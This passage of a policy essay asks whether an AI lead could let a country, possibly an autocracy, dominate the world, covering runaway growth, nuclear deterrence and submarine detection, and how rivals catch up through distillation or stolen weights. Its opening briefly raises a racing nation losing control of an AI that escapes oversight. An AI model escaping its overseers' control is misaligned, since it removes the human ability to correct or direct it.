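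Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that even a country with a runaway lead might not gain a decisive advantage, because it could lose control of its own AI. A country that raced through 15 levels in a few months would have little time to check whether each new system still followed orders. If the AI escaped control, no government would be able to use it to rule the world. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that any progress fast enough to give a decisive advantage is also the kind most likely to go out of control.

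This makes an autocratic victory less likely, but only by replacing some of the risk of permanent tyranny with a risk of human extinction or rule by machines. It doesn't remove the rest of that risk, because a regime that moved very fast might keep control through skill or luck. It is a much stronger argument against racing than against the premise that a lead could become decisive.

### Winning by growth alone

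A country might also come to dominate the world without attacking anyone, by growing until every other economy was negligible by comparison. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrializing nations pulled away from the rest of the world, and presents American dominance in AI as the goal. Forethought goes further and asks whether the leader could end up producing more than 99 percent of the world's output.

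Under ordinary growth it could not. If two economies both grow at 3 percent a year, the larger one stays the same multiple of the smaller one for ever. Forethought's argument is that AI and robots would change this by letting countries turn output directly into more workers, who produce more output, which pays for still more workers. The growth rate would then rise as the economy got bigger. In Forethought's simplest model it rises in proportion to the size of the economy, which gives the equation

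Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time, and k is a constant that sets the pace. Take two countries, one with twice the output of the other, and choose k so that the larger begins by growing at 4 percent a year and the smaller at 2 percent. After 20 years the larger economy is 6 times the size of the smaller. After 24 years it is 26 times the size. In year 25 the equation makes the larger economy infinite, which shows that the model must fail before then, but the gap could become enormous first.

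The model assumes that countries neither trade nor learn from each other, and Forethought relaxes these assumptions in turn. Trade helps the laggards, because countries that trade freely grow like one large economy. The United States has about 25 percent of world output, so if it went alone, the other 75 percent could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To be sure of winning, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output at the start. Forethought thinks a leader in AI could get there. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. (Eight times 25 percent is impossible, but the figure roughly works if American output goes from a third of everyone else's to eight thirds of it.)

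No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips in particular depend on suppliers in many countries. Forethought supposes that cutting off trade might reduce everyone's output to a third of its previous level for a while. A leader that began with more than half of total output would still have more than half, and if its economy was doubling every year, it would soon make up the loss.

A third objection, which Forethought finds much harder to answer, is that lagging countries can copy the leader. The leader has to invent each technology, while the others can, for example, buy a robot and take it apart. To stay ahead, the leader's government would have to stop its own companies from selling their best products abroad, and Forethought doubts that the United States as it now works would do so. It tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world,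 but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. It is unsure whether any country would make that effort.

An autocracy might find such an effort easier, since it can order companies to give up foreign sales and punish those that refuse. China currently does close to the opposite, letting its laboratories publish models that anyone can download. It also starts from a weaker position, because America and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output, and Forethought considers it most likely that they will outgrow the autocracies. China would first have to use a lead in AI to raise its own bloc's share above half.

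All this needs growth far beyond most forecasts. Forethought says output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one economy to leave the others behind. RAND, an American research organization, estimates from a model of the years 2025 to 2045 that embracing AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to annual growth. An economy that would otherwise have grown by 2 percent a year would then double about every 12 years. That would be a historic boom, but other countries would still have decades to copy the leader.

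Even a successful leader might not stay ahead, because growth based on new technology slows when there is little left to invent, and other countries then catch up. Forethought argues that a country that claimed most of the solar system while it was ahead would keep its advantage even after everyone had the same technology, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. This part of the economic argument comes closest to showing that a lead would be permanent, but it is also the most speculative. If each country could claim space only in proportion to its share of the world economy, the leader would keep its dominance but not increase it. It is unknown whether the first country to arrive could take nearly everything.

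Forethought deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force. A government that watched a rival's share of world output climb past 60, 80 and 90 percent would know that the rival was on course to dominate, and could threaten war to prevent that while it still had the means.

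## Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the losing side

A country that had completely lost the AI race could still destroy the winner's cities if its nuclear weapons survived long enough to be used. This is the clearest reason to doubt that a lead in AI would become world domination. The threat of retaliation depends on second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike. That capability depends on how many warheads would survive the attack, not how many the country had beforehand.

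In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to take this ability away:

- Destroy the arsenal. The attacker hits every silo, bomber base, submarine and mobile launcher more or less at once. Strategists call an attack on an enemy's nuclear weapons a counterforce strike, and one that destroys them all a "splendid first strike".
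- Cut command and communications. The weapons survive, but nobody can order their crews to fire.
- Intercept the missiles. The enemy fires back, and missile defenses stop nearly everything.

An attacker would probably combine these methods. A cyberattack that delayed the order to retaliate by 15 minutes would give the attacker's warheads time to land, and interceptors would then only have to stop the missiles that survived. No single method has to work perfectly, but together they have to prevent nearly all of the retaliation.

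### Why deterrence would probably survive

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think it unlikely that AI will defeat a second strike, mainly because of submarines. A missile submarine can stay underwater for months, somewhere in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks almost all radio waves, so radar cannot reach it. Low-frequency sound travels a long way, but the ocean distorts it. Submarines are also getting quieter while shipping makes the sea noisier. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without having detected each other.

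AI could help find submarines by combining clues that are useless separately, such as faint sounds, the disturbance that a steel hull makes in the earth's magnetic field, slight wakes visible to radar satellites, and reports from underwater drones. The two accept that this would improve tracking but doubt that it would do so enough. Most underwater drones cannot travel far or communicate secretly over long distances, and a navy can sabotage sensors that an enemy leaves in its waters or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers as decoys. They cite the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

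Many countermeasures are cheap and need no advanced AI. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on trucks, which they could make harder to track by hanging nets over roads, building dummy trucks or driving faster. Cheap countermeasures also work against missile defense, since a decoy usually costs much less than the interceptor it wastes. Winter-Levy mentions an American plan that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

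Command networks look more vulnerable because AI is already good at finding flaws in software. But the American network has more than 150 separate systems, and some countries have command bunkers 700 meters underground. An attacker would need to stay hidden inside the network for a long time, and a defender who found the intruder might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming. Even a completely successful attack might not prevent retaliation. Each British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. The captain opens it after judging that Britain has been destroyed, and it may order a nuclear strike.

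No one can rehearse the attack, either. A navy can practice following one submarine but not sinking all of them, and an attacker cannot test its malware on the enemy's real command network. A leader would have to launch hundreds of warheads based on an AI system's report that it had found every target and identified every decoy. The RAND researcher Edward Geist thinks AI may make such reports less trustworthy, because it can help the side hiding its weapons deceive the attacker. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* quotes Geist's phrase for this, a "fog of war machine".

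### The case that AI would make a first strike affordable

Strategists worried that hidden nuclear weapons could be found even before today's AI existed. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) warned that new sensors and data analysis might expose both submarines and mobile missiles. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive, and that AI could lower the cost by the mid-2030s.

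The argument uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for a weapon with what the other side pays to neutralize it. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. The defender must then spend ten dollars for every dollar the attacker spends, and missile defense is hopeless. If AI lowers the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the defender spends only ten cents for every dollar the attacker spends and can afford to build a missile defense.

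Pimpale describes several huge projects that the savings could pay for. Radar satellites would look for the wakes that moving submarines leave on the surface, which researchers have detected in some conditions. Other satellites would use lasers to look for the submarines themselves, down to about 200 meters in clear weather. These methods would detect submarines only intermittently, so underwater drones would have to track them continuously. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would target any missiles that survived the first strike.

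The argument is weakest on the size of the savings. Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper, which would bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, but the example needs a hundredfold cut. The financial evidence comes from two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales. If AI did all of that work for free, their costs would fall by a factor of between two and three. The rest of the money goes on building and launching rockets. Pimpale expects savings there too, because engineers do part of the work and some components cost far more than their materials. For example, a satellite's star tracker can sell for over $100,000 and contain a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. A tenfold saving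 is therefore imaginable, but a hundredfold one would probably need robots and mass production as well.

The example also assumes that only one side's costs fall. If the losing side had AI a year behind the best, its missiles and decoys would get cheaper too. If a missile and an interceptor each cost $100,000, the cost ratio would be one to one, and decoys would shift the advantage back to the side firing the missiles. Pimpale's case is therefore much stronger for a wide gap in AI than for a narrow one.

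Winter-Levy and Lalwani could be wrong too, since their confidence rests partly on today's prices for drones and sensors. The two sides agree about most of the physics but disagree about whether the searcher can build new equipment faster than the hider can adapt. Neither has evidence from a period when AI did most of the engineering.

### An autocracy as the attacker

Most writers on this subject ask whether the United States could disarm Russia or China. The fear behind the AI race is that an autocracy could disarm the United States, Britain and France, and the answer to that question may be different. The warhead and fleet figures below come from *World nuclear forces* (2026), by Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda, who count nuclear weapons for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The number of American submarines at sea comes from the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear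 Modernization Programs*.

| | Usable warheads, January 2026 | Missile submarines | Usually at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 14 | 8 to 10 |
| France | 290 | 4 | at least 1 |
| Britain | 225 | 4 | 1 |
| China | 620 | 6 | about 1 |

In one way the three democracies are easier targets than Russia or China, because none of them has mobile launchers on land. American politicians would not accept trucks carrying nuclear missiles on public roads. Apart from the submarines at sea, almost all of the three countries' nuclear forces are normally at known locations, including America's 400 missiles in silos. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the argument, therefore considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind. The attacker would have to find a few submarines and hit everything else before anyone could fire back. Missiles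 launched from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, and Pimpale estimates that leaders need at least 15 to assess a warning and order a counterstrike.

In other ways, American submarines are harder to track than Soviet ones were. Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the Atlantic, and from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking them there. American submarines sail straight into the open Pacific and Atlantic, so a Chinese search would have to cover both oceans, far from Chinese ports. China's missile submarines mostly stay near home.

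China also has too few warheads. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it has about 410 for its land-based intercontinental missiles and 72 for its submarines. Planners have traditionally aimed two warheads at each silo in case one fails, so the American silos alone would take 800. China's stockpile grew by only about 20 warheads in 2025. It would first need either a much larger arsenal or extremely accurate new weapons. American intelligence would have a good chance of noticing a much larger arsenal, although Pimpale suggests that an attacker might disguise weapons in orbit as something harmless, such as data centers.

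A regime that wanted to rule the whole world would also have to disarm Russia, which has about 4,400 usable warheads and many mobile launchers, and then deal with India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Some of these countries might side with the winner. But if any of them kept its independence and a secure second strike, the regime would not rule the whole world.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument about reluctance also applies differently to an autocratic attacker. They point out that American leaders held back when they alone had the bomb, partly because they thought the public would not tolerate a surprise attack. A dictator has less to fear from public opinion, and Pimpale suggests that authoritarian regimes may be more willing to absorb losses. Moral restraint may therefore be weaker in an autocracy. But the fear of retaliation may be just as strong, because a dictator who is safe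 at home could lose his capital, his security forces and his life.

### The odds of finding every submarine

Suppose eight American submarines are at sea, and the attacker has the same chance *p* of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all eight is then *p*⁸. If one British and one French submarine are added, the chance of finding all ten is *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of finding each submarine | All 8 found | All 10 found |
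|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 35% |
| 95% | 66% | 60% |
| 99% | 92% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.0% |

An attacker with a 95 percent chance of finding each of eight American submarines would still miss at least one about a third of the time. The attacker also has to sink the submarines it finds, and if each attempt has a 95 percent chance of success, the chance of destroying all eight falls to 44 percent.

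The 66 percent chance of finding all eight submarines assumes that each is found independently, and it may be too low or too high. If the attacker relies on one new sensor that works against either every submarine or none, the chance rises to 95 percent, but in the other 5 percent of cases the whole fleet survives, with roughly 700 warheads. If the attacker has so few drones that following one submarine means neglecting another, misses tend to happen one at a time, and the chance of finding all eight could be as low as 60 percent. Sinking the first submarine might also alert the others and make each of them harder to catch.

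If a first strike missed one American submarine, missile defense might stop that submarine's warheads. Each submarine carries 20 missiles with four or five warheads each, or about 90 warheads. America now has only 44 interceptors, which according to Pimpale hit their targets about 55 percent of the time. If an autocracy had enough interceptors of that quality to fire four at each of 90 warheads, about four warheads would get through. If it fired ten at each, the chance of any getting through would be only 3 percent. That would take 900 interceptors, which would cost $9 billion at $10 million each or $90 million at $100,000 each. Nine decoys for every warhead would raise both costs tenfold.

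These calculations make a shield look affordable even at today's prices, which is a reason to doubt them. They assume that every interceptor is in the right place and that each has an independent chance of hitting. But most interceptors in orbit are on the wrong side of the planet at any moment, so the attacker would need many times more of them. And if a new decoy fools one interceptor, it will probably fool all ten.

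Whether four warheads getting through would deter an attack is a political question, and specialists disagree about it. Most academics think it would, because losing even a few cities would far outweigh any gain. American governments have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and have planned to destroy as many enemy weapons as possible if war came. A ruler who expected to gain permanent control of the world might accept losses that would have deterred a Cold War leader. But that ruler could not know the losses in advance, because missing one submarine would mean 90 warheads and missing a shared flaw would mean hundreds.

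### Whether the defender would adapt in time

Winter-Levy argues that a "window of vulnerability" opens if AI turns into military advantage faster than other countries adjust their nuclear forces. Winter-Levy and Lalwani both acknowledge that very rapid self-improvement by AI could change their conclusion, but they expect political caution and slow-moving armed forces to delay the use of even a sudden breakthrough.

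Big weapons take a long time to replace. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, points out that builders began America's first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expect to finish it in 2031. The navy will use the class until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead usually take a decade. The paper *International Security* considers a case in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. Before the last of the twelve planned submarines first went to sea, sensors would be 50 years ahead of anything its designers had expected it to face in its working life.

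That speed is hypothetical, and even before a navy gets a new submarine, it can send more of its existing ones to sea, change their routes, and release decoys. Generous and colleagues think the United States could probably always keep some way to retaliate by preparing many different kinds of weapon, including some it developed but never deployed. They acknowledge that this could start an arms race.

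The visibility of the attacker's progress may matter as much as its speed. Building a hundred thousand orbital interceptors, or filling an ocean with drones, would give other countries years of warning. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would take two to five years to build what it needed. But if AI learned to find submarines in data that a country was already collecting, rivals would have nothing new to photograph. Such a breakthrough is the most dangerous kind for the defender, but it would also be the hardest for the attacker to trust, because the attacker could confirm only some of the submarines' positions without revealing what it knew.

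### Defeat without a moment to retaliate

Amodei also worries that an autocracy might take over other countries using only AI surveillance and propaganda, with no clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. No president would launch missiles because a foreign chatbot had become popular, or because a hostile government had read millions of private messages. If these methods eventually produced a government that did whatever the autocracy wanted, that government would control its country's nuclear weapons, and they would no longer deter the autocracy.

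Generous and colleagues describe a related problem. Deterrence works only if the attacker expects the victim to know who was responsible. Satellites can show where a missile came from, but AI might help a country design a cyberattack that nobody can trace, or a disease that spreads for a long time before anyone falls ill. An attacker could also use AI to spread false evidence about who did it. A country that could only guess who had attacked it would be very unlikely to start a nuclear war.

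It is uncertain how much an autocracy could achieve by such means. Generous and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which AI changed strongly held opinions about 15 percent of the time, much more often than people did. The experiment took place on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, which is very different from persuading a country to give up its independence. No foreign power has ever taken control of a nuclear-armed state through propaganda. A takeover would have to get past rival parties, courts, newspapers and intelligence agencies, and many of the people in them would have their own AI. The possibility is still hard to dismiss, mainly because a successful campaign would be difficult to detect.

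Open pressure has a poor record against nuclear powers. Winter-Levy notes that the American and South Korean economies together are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries have had little success making it do what they want. The United States has an economy about 15 times the size of Russia's but still cannot dictate to Russia on matters that Russia's rulers care about deeply. Once both sides have nuclear weapons, the outcome of a dispute depends less on which side is stronger and more on which is willing to run a greater risk of war. A country defending its own independence would normally be willing to risk more than a country trying to take it away.

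A working nuclear deterrent would protect the United States from an ultimatum demanding surrender. It would be less useful against many small demands, none worth a nuclear war, such as accepting Chinese technical standards, dropping a trade restriction or withdrawing from a base. Even if each concession could be reversed, together they could leave the country formally independent but much less free to act.

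### Allies without nuclear weapons

Most of the world's democracies have no nuclear weapons. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Germany and Poland depend on an American promise to defend them, and keeping it could mean risking American cities to protect foreign ones. Taiwan has no formal promise.

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) points out that nuclear weapons deter only attacks that a country could credibly answer with a nuclear strike. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because a threat to start a nuclear war over Ukraine would not have been believable. Conventional forces usually decide such wars, and a country with far better AI could expect to win them. Goldstein and Salib conclude that the losing side could no longer police the world but could still defend its own territory. They doubt, for instance, that the United States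 could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

A formal ally with American troops on its soil is better protected than Ukraine was, because an invader would have to kill Americans. But America's promise to defend its allies depends on the government of the day, and European leaders have begun to prepare in case it fails. In July 2025 Britain and France agreed that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, and declared that both would respond to any extreme threat to Europe. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would increase its stockpile. Kristensen and Korda describe the cooperation as a possible supplement to American protection rather than a replacement, and the two countries together have about a seventh as many usable warheads as the United States. No democracy in East Asia has nuclear weapons, and India has no treaty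 obligation to defend Japan or Taiwan.

Some threatened countries, such as Japan and South Korea, have the industry and expertise to build their own nuclear weapons. But they would need time, and an autocracy that was already ahead would have a strong reason to act before they finished.

### The temptation to strike first

A country that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would be under pressure to use it while it still could. Its leaders might attack the rival's satellites or data centers, or threaten nuclear war unless the rival stopped building. The leading country would know this and might strike first to prevent it. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, defines strategic stability as a situation in which neither side feels this pressure. Fear of a breakthrough could destroy that stability even if the breakthrough never came. The retired general John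 Shanahan writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to locate submarines reliably could erode a country's confidence in its ability to retaliate.

A frightened government could take steps that preserved deterrence but made an accidental war more likely. It could order its forces to fire as soon as sensors indicated an attack. It could let more officers launch without the president's approval, so that killing the president would not prevent retaliation. Goldstein and Salib also consider "dead hand" systems, which would fire automatically unless someone regularly sent a signal to prevent it. The Soviet Union built something similar, called Perimeter, although accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. In Goldstein and Salib's most extreme example, a weaker state hides a large stockpile in a remote place and threatens to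 detonate it there. Missile defenses could not stop the explosion, which might ruin the world's climate.

All of these would make a disarming strike much less attractive, but they would also remove people who might catch a mistake. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) expects states that are less sure of their second strike to take more dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces. So deterrence may be more likely to fail through a war that neither side planned than through a successful first strike.

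Treaties could reduce the pressure by limiting satellites or interceptors. Pimpale sees little reason for the leading country to sign one, because only the trailing country would gain. But the leading country would gain something if its rival would otherwise keep its missiles on hair-trigger alert.

### Which defeats deterrence prevents

Nuclear weapons would probably still prevent an autocracy from invading the United States, Britain or France, or from openly forcing them to surrender. To overcome that protection, the autocracy would need a wide lead in AI, a large and partly visible construction program, several years without an adequate response from its rivals, and a ruler willing to risk the regime on an unrehearsed attack. This combination is possible, but much less likely than gaining the lead in AI alone.

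Nuclear weapons give less protection to countries that don't have them. They protect least against gradual influence from inside a country, because there may never be an attack to retaliate against.

Nuclear weapons would also protect the autocracy. Foreign armies overthrew Hitler, but they could not safely do the same to a regime with a secure second strike, however cruel it was to its own people. Nuclear weapons make permanent tyranny over the whole world less likely, but they remove one way that a tyranny confined to its own borders might end.

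Deterrence is also much better at protecting a country that needs a decade to catch up than one that never does, because the risk of being disarmed accumulates over time. If an autocracy that stayed ahead had a 1 percent chance each year of finding a way to disarm its rivals, it would have a 10 percent chance of finding one within ten years and a 39 percent chance within 50.

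## How quickly the losing side could catch up

How long other countries would be in danger depends on the speed of diffusion, the spread of a technology from those who first have it to others. A leader whose rivals can match its AI within months has little time to build a missile shield or outgrow the rest of the world economy. Diffusion has been fast so far, but most of the evidence comes from Chinese companies catching up with American ones. If China led, the democracies would have to catch up, and they might find it easier or harder than Chinese companies have.

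### How far behind Chinese models are

Since 2023, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months.

Many Chinese models are "open-weight", which means that anyone can download their weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most leading American companies sell access to "closed" models, whose weights they keep secret. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the release of each open-weight model and the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the lag was 64 days. DeepSeek-R1, which alarmed American investors in January 2025, had been 130 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag for the best open-weight models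 since January 2026 at about four months.

Other evaluators find longer gaps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, as The Decoder reported in *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The choice of test explains some of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months where the questions were public, but by eight to ten months where they were private. Developers can prepare models for public questions, deliberately or by accident. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the way Chinese laboratories treat benchmarks makes them look slightly closer to the frontier than they are.

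All these figures compare models that customers can use. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real gap between the laboratories could be larger.

### How AI spreads

Using published research is the way to catch up that takes the fewest resources. Rivals can often manage without the full method, because once they know that something works, they know where to put their effort. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months, some with several times less computing power.

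Rediscovering a rival's method still takes work. Even a company that understood the method on the day of release might need three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. Epoch AI also notes that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. They would not need so many experiments if they could just copy what works.

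Researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them, but they move in both directions. Junior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. At present, these moves probably help the leader at least as much as the followers.

A follower can run, modify and further train an open-weight model, but does not learn everything about how its makers built it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases, and none included the full recipe for the training data. Running the largest models also takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, for example, needs specialized chips in a data center, and American companies make almost all of the chips that can run it.

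Even if the leader publishes nothing, a follower that can buy access to its models can use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, probably with their government's knowledge, and called distillation the core of their strategy.

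The agencies probably overstate the importance of distillation. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert calculates that DeepSeek's share of the exchanges Anthropic detected, about 150,000, was too small to matter. Moonshot and MiniMax collected enough to improve their models meaningfully, but Lambert doubts that distillation was crucial even for them. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also calls it useful but far from the main source of Chinese progress. The agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out months before either existed. At most, those two could have helped with later versions of V3.

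Epoch AI estimates that distillation, or training on a rival's answers, might let a company match that rival with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. Small models cannot acquire all of a large model's abilities this way. When DeepSeek trained other models on R1's answers, one with 32 billion parameters scored 73 percent on a hard mathematics test, close to R1's 80 percent, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 29 percent. The best models also depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts rather than another model's answers, so a follower has to supply the compute for that training itself.

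Stealing the weights would give a follower the whole model at once. A trillion weights stored at one byte each would fit on a portable drive. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone posted them online about a week later. Companies guard their best models much more closely, but they also face professional spies.

The losing side could steal the leader's model weights, but it would still need enough chips to use them. The Soviet Union faced a similar problem after its spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb in 1945. It did not test its copy until 1949, largely because it had to find uranium and build a reactor to make the plutonium. Stolen weights also go out of date as the leader develops better models. They would be much more useful if the model could do AI research, because a thief with enough compute could use it to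 build the next one.

Falling costs also help followers. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a country could afford a task that costs ten times its budget today in about 11 months. But the leader's costs fall too, so it can run far more copies of the same AI or spend the savings on something better.

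### Chips and export controls

Compute is harder to acquire than knowledge because it depends on chips made in factories, while knowledge can be sent abroad by email. American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10 percent, according to Kahl in Foreign Affairs. American export controls are meant to preserve that advantage by restricting sales to China of chips and the machines that make them.

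The controls work because a few companies, nearly all in democracies, supply things that nobody else can make. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory to receive data quickly enough, and China cannot yet make it in large quantities. According to an analysis of company plans that Anthropic cites, Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The percentage falls because Nvidia's output grows faster. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, so Nvidia's output understates the American total.

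Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

Chinese companies have found ways around the controls. Prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which is possible because the law covers the sale of chips and not their use over the internet. In December 2025 President Trump also agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, then Nvidia's second most powerful chip.

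In a July 2026 Council on Foreign Relations interview, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, CFR fellow Chris McGuire put China six to eight months behind and argued that it was becoming more dependent on American technology as it tried to keep up. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand. McGuire and Anthropic both want tighter controls, but China's dependence is hard to dispute. Epoch AI doubts the gap will narrow much in the next two or three years, but thinks China has a better chance of making enough good chips of its own over a longer period.

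### If an autocracy were ahead

China would have to overcome its shortage of compute to take a lasting lead, and how it did so would affect how easily others could catch up.

An autocracy might take the lead by discovering a much more efficient way to train AI. This would be its quickest route, but the advantage would also be the easiest to copy, because it would be knowledge. Once the democracies learned or rediscovered the method, they could apply it with about seven times as much compute as the autocracy has. If the method was one of the improvements that pay off only in very large training runs, they might gain more from it than the autocracy did.

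China might instead get ahead with foreign chips it had bought, rented or smuggled. The United States and its allies could then stop renting data centers to Chinese users and stop selling new chips to China. China would keep the chips already on its territory, but these would become outdated within a few years.

If China's chip industry became better than the rest of the world's, democracies would find it much harder to catch up. China could keep its best chips and chipmaking machines for itself, leaving democracies with the shortage China faces now. But China would first need to develop alternatives to ASML's machines, make advanced memory, fix its software and build factories on an enormous scale. Foreign governments would probably see this coming years in advance. China could also gain on its rivals without making better chips if a war over Taiwan destroyed TSMC's factories.

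The democracies would have one serious disadvantage as followers: an autocracy can be more secretive. American companies sell access to their models, publish some of their research and employ many foreign scientists. If China took the lead, its government could forbid publication, reserve the best model for its own agencies and stop researchers from leaving the country. Restricting access to the model would almost completely prevent distillation, which Lambert thinks is nearly impossible to stop while a company sells access.

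Chinese laboratories currently publish more than American ones, but they have a reason to while they are behind, since giving models away is a good way to win users. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories already seem to be keeping their best models private. Their average lag of seven months therefore shows how fast a country can follow a fairly open leader. The lag behind a secretive leader might be considerably longer, even for followers with more compute.

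Secrecy would have drawbacks for the leader too. Chinese companies would lose foreign customers and so have less money to buy chips. And the more widely China used its best AI in offices, factories and military units, the more people could copy or describe it.

### Inventing AI and using it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains more power from using a major technology throughout its economy than from inventing it. His 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* compares three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States became the dominant economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and standardized manufacturing across many American industries. A century later, Japan was ahead in important parts of electronics but did not overtake the United States, where businesses adopted computers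 more widely. In both cases, Ding gives much of the credit to schools and universities that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers.

If AI follows this pattern, a country with slightly worse models could still become the stronger power, and the advantage would take decades to build. That makes a sudden, permanent victory less likely. But the democracies could also have the best models and still lose ground. Ding has found that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them, while Anthropic worries that the Chinese government's campaign to put AI into every industry will succeed.

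Kahl's forecast of a lopsided balance fits Ding's argument. Kahl considers the difference between the best American and Chinese models already marginal for routine work such as translating documents or answering customers. China could therefore gain a great deal from using AI widely, even without the best models.

Ding's history is less helpful if AI can do the work of adoption itself. Factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors because people had to redesign buildings and learn new skills. If AI could redesign the factory and operate the machines, a country would need far fewer trained engineers to adopt it, and the country with the best AI might also be the fastest to use it.

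### Matching the leader's old level

A follower can keep reaching the leader's earlier level without getting any closer to the leader. Suppose the leader's AI has a capability of 100, the follower's has 50, and the leader's doubles every year. One kind of follower copies everything a year late, while another improves faster and triples its capability every year:

| Year | Leader | Follower that copies a year late | Follower that triples every year |
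|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 450 |

The follower that copies the leader always reaches the capability the leader had a year earlier, which is at most half of what the leader has now. The follower that improves faster than the leader overtakes it during the second year.

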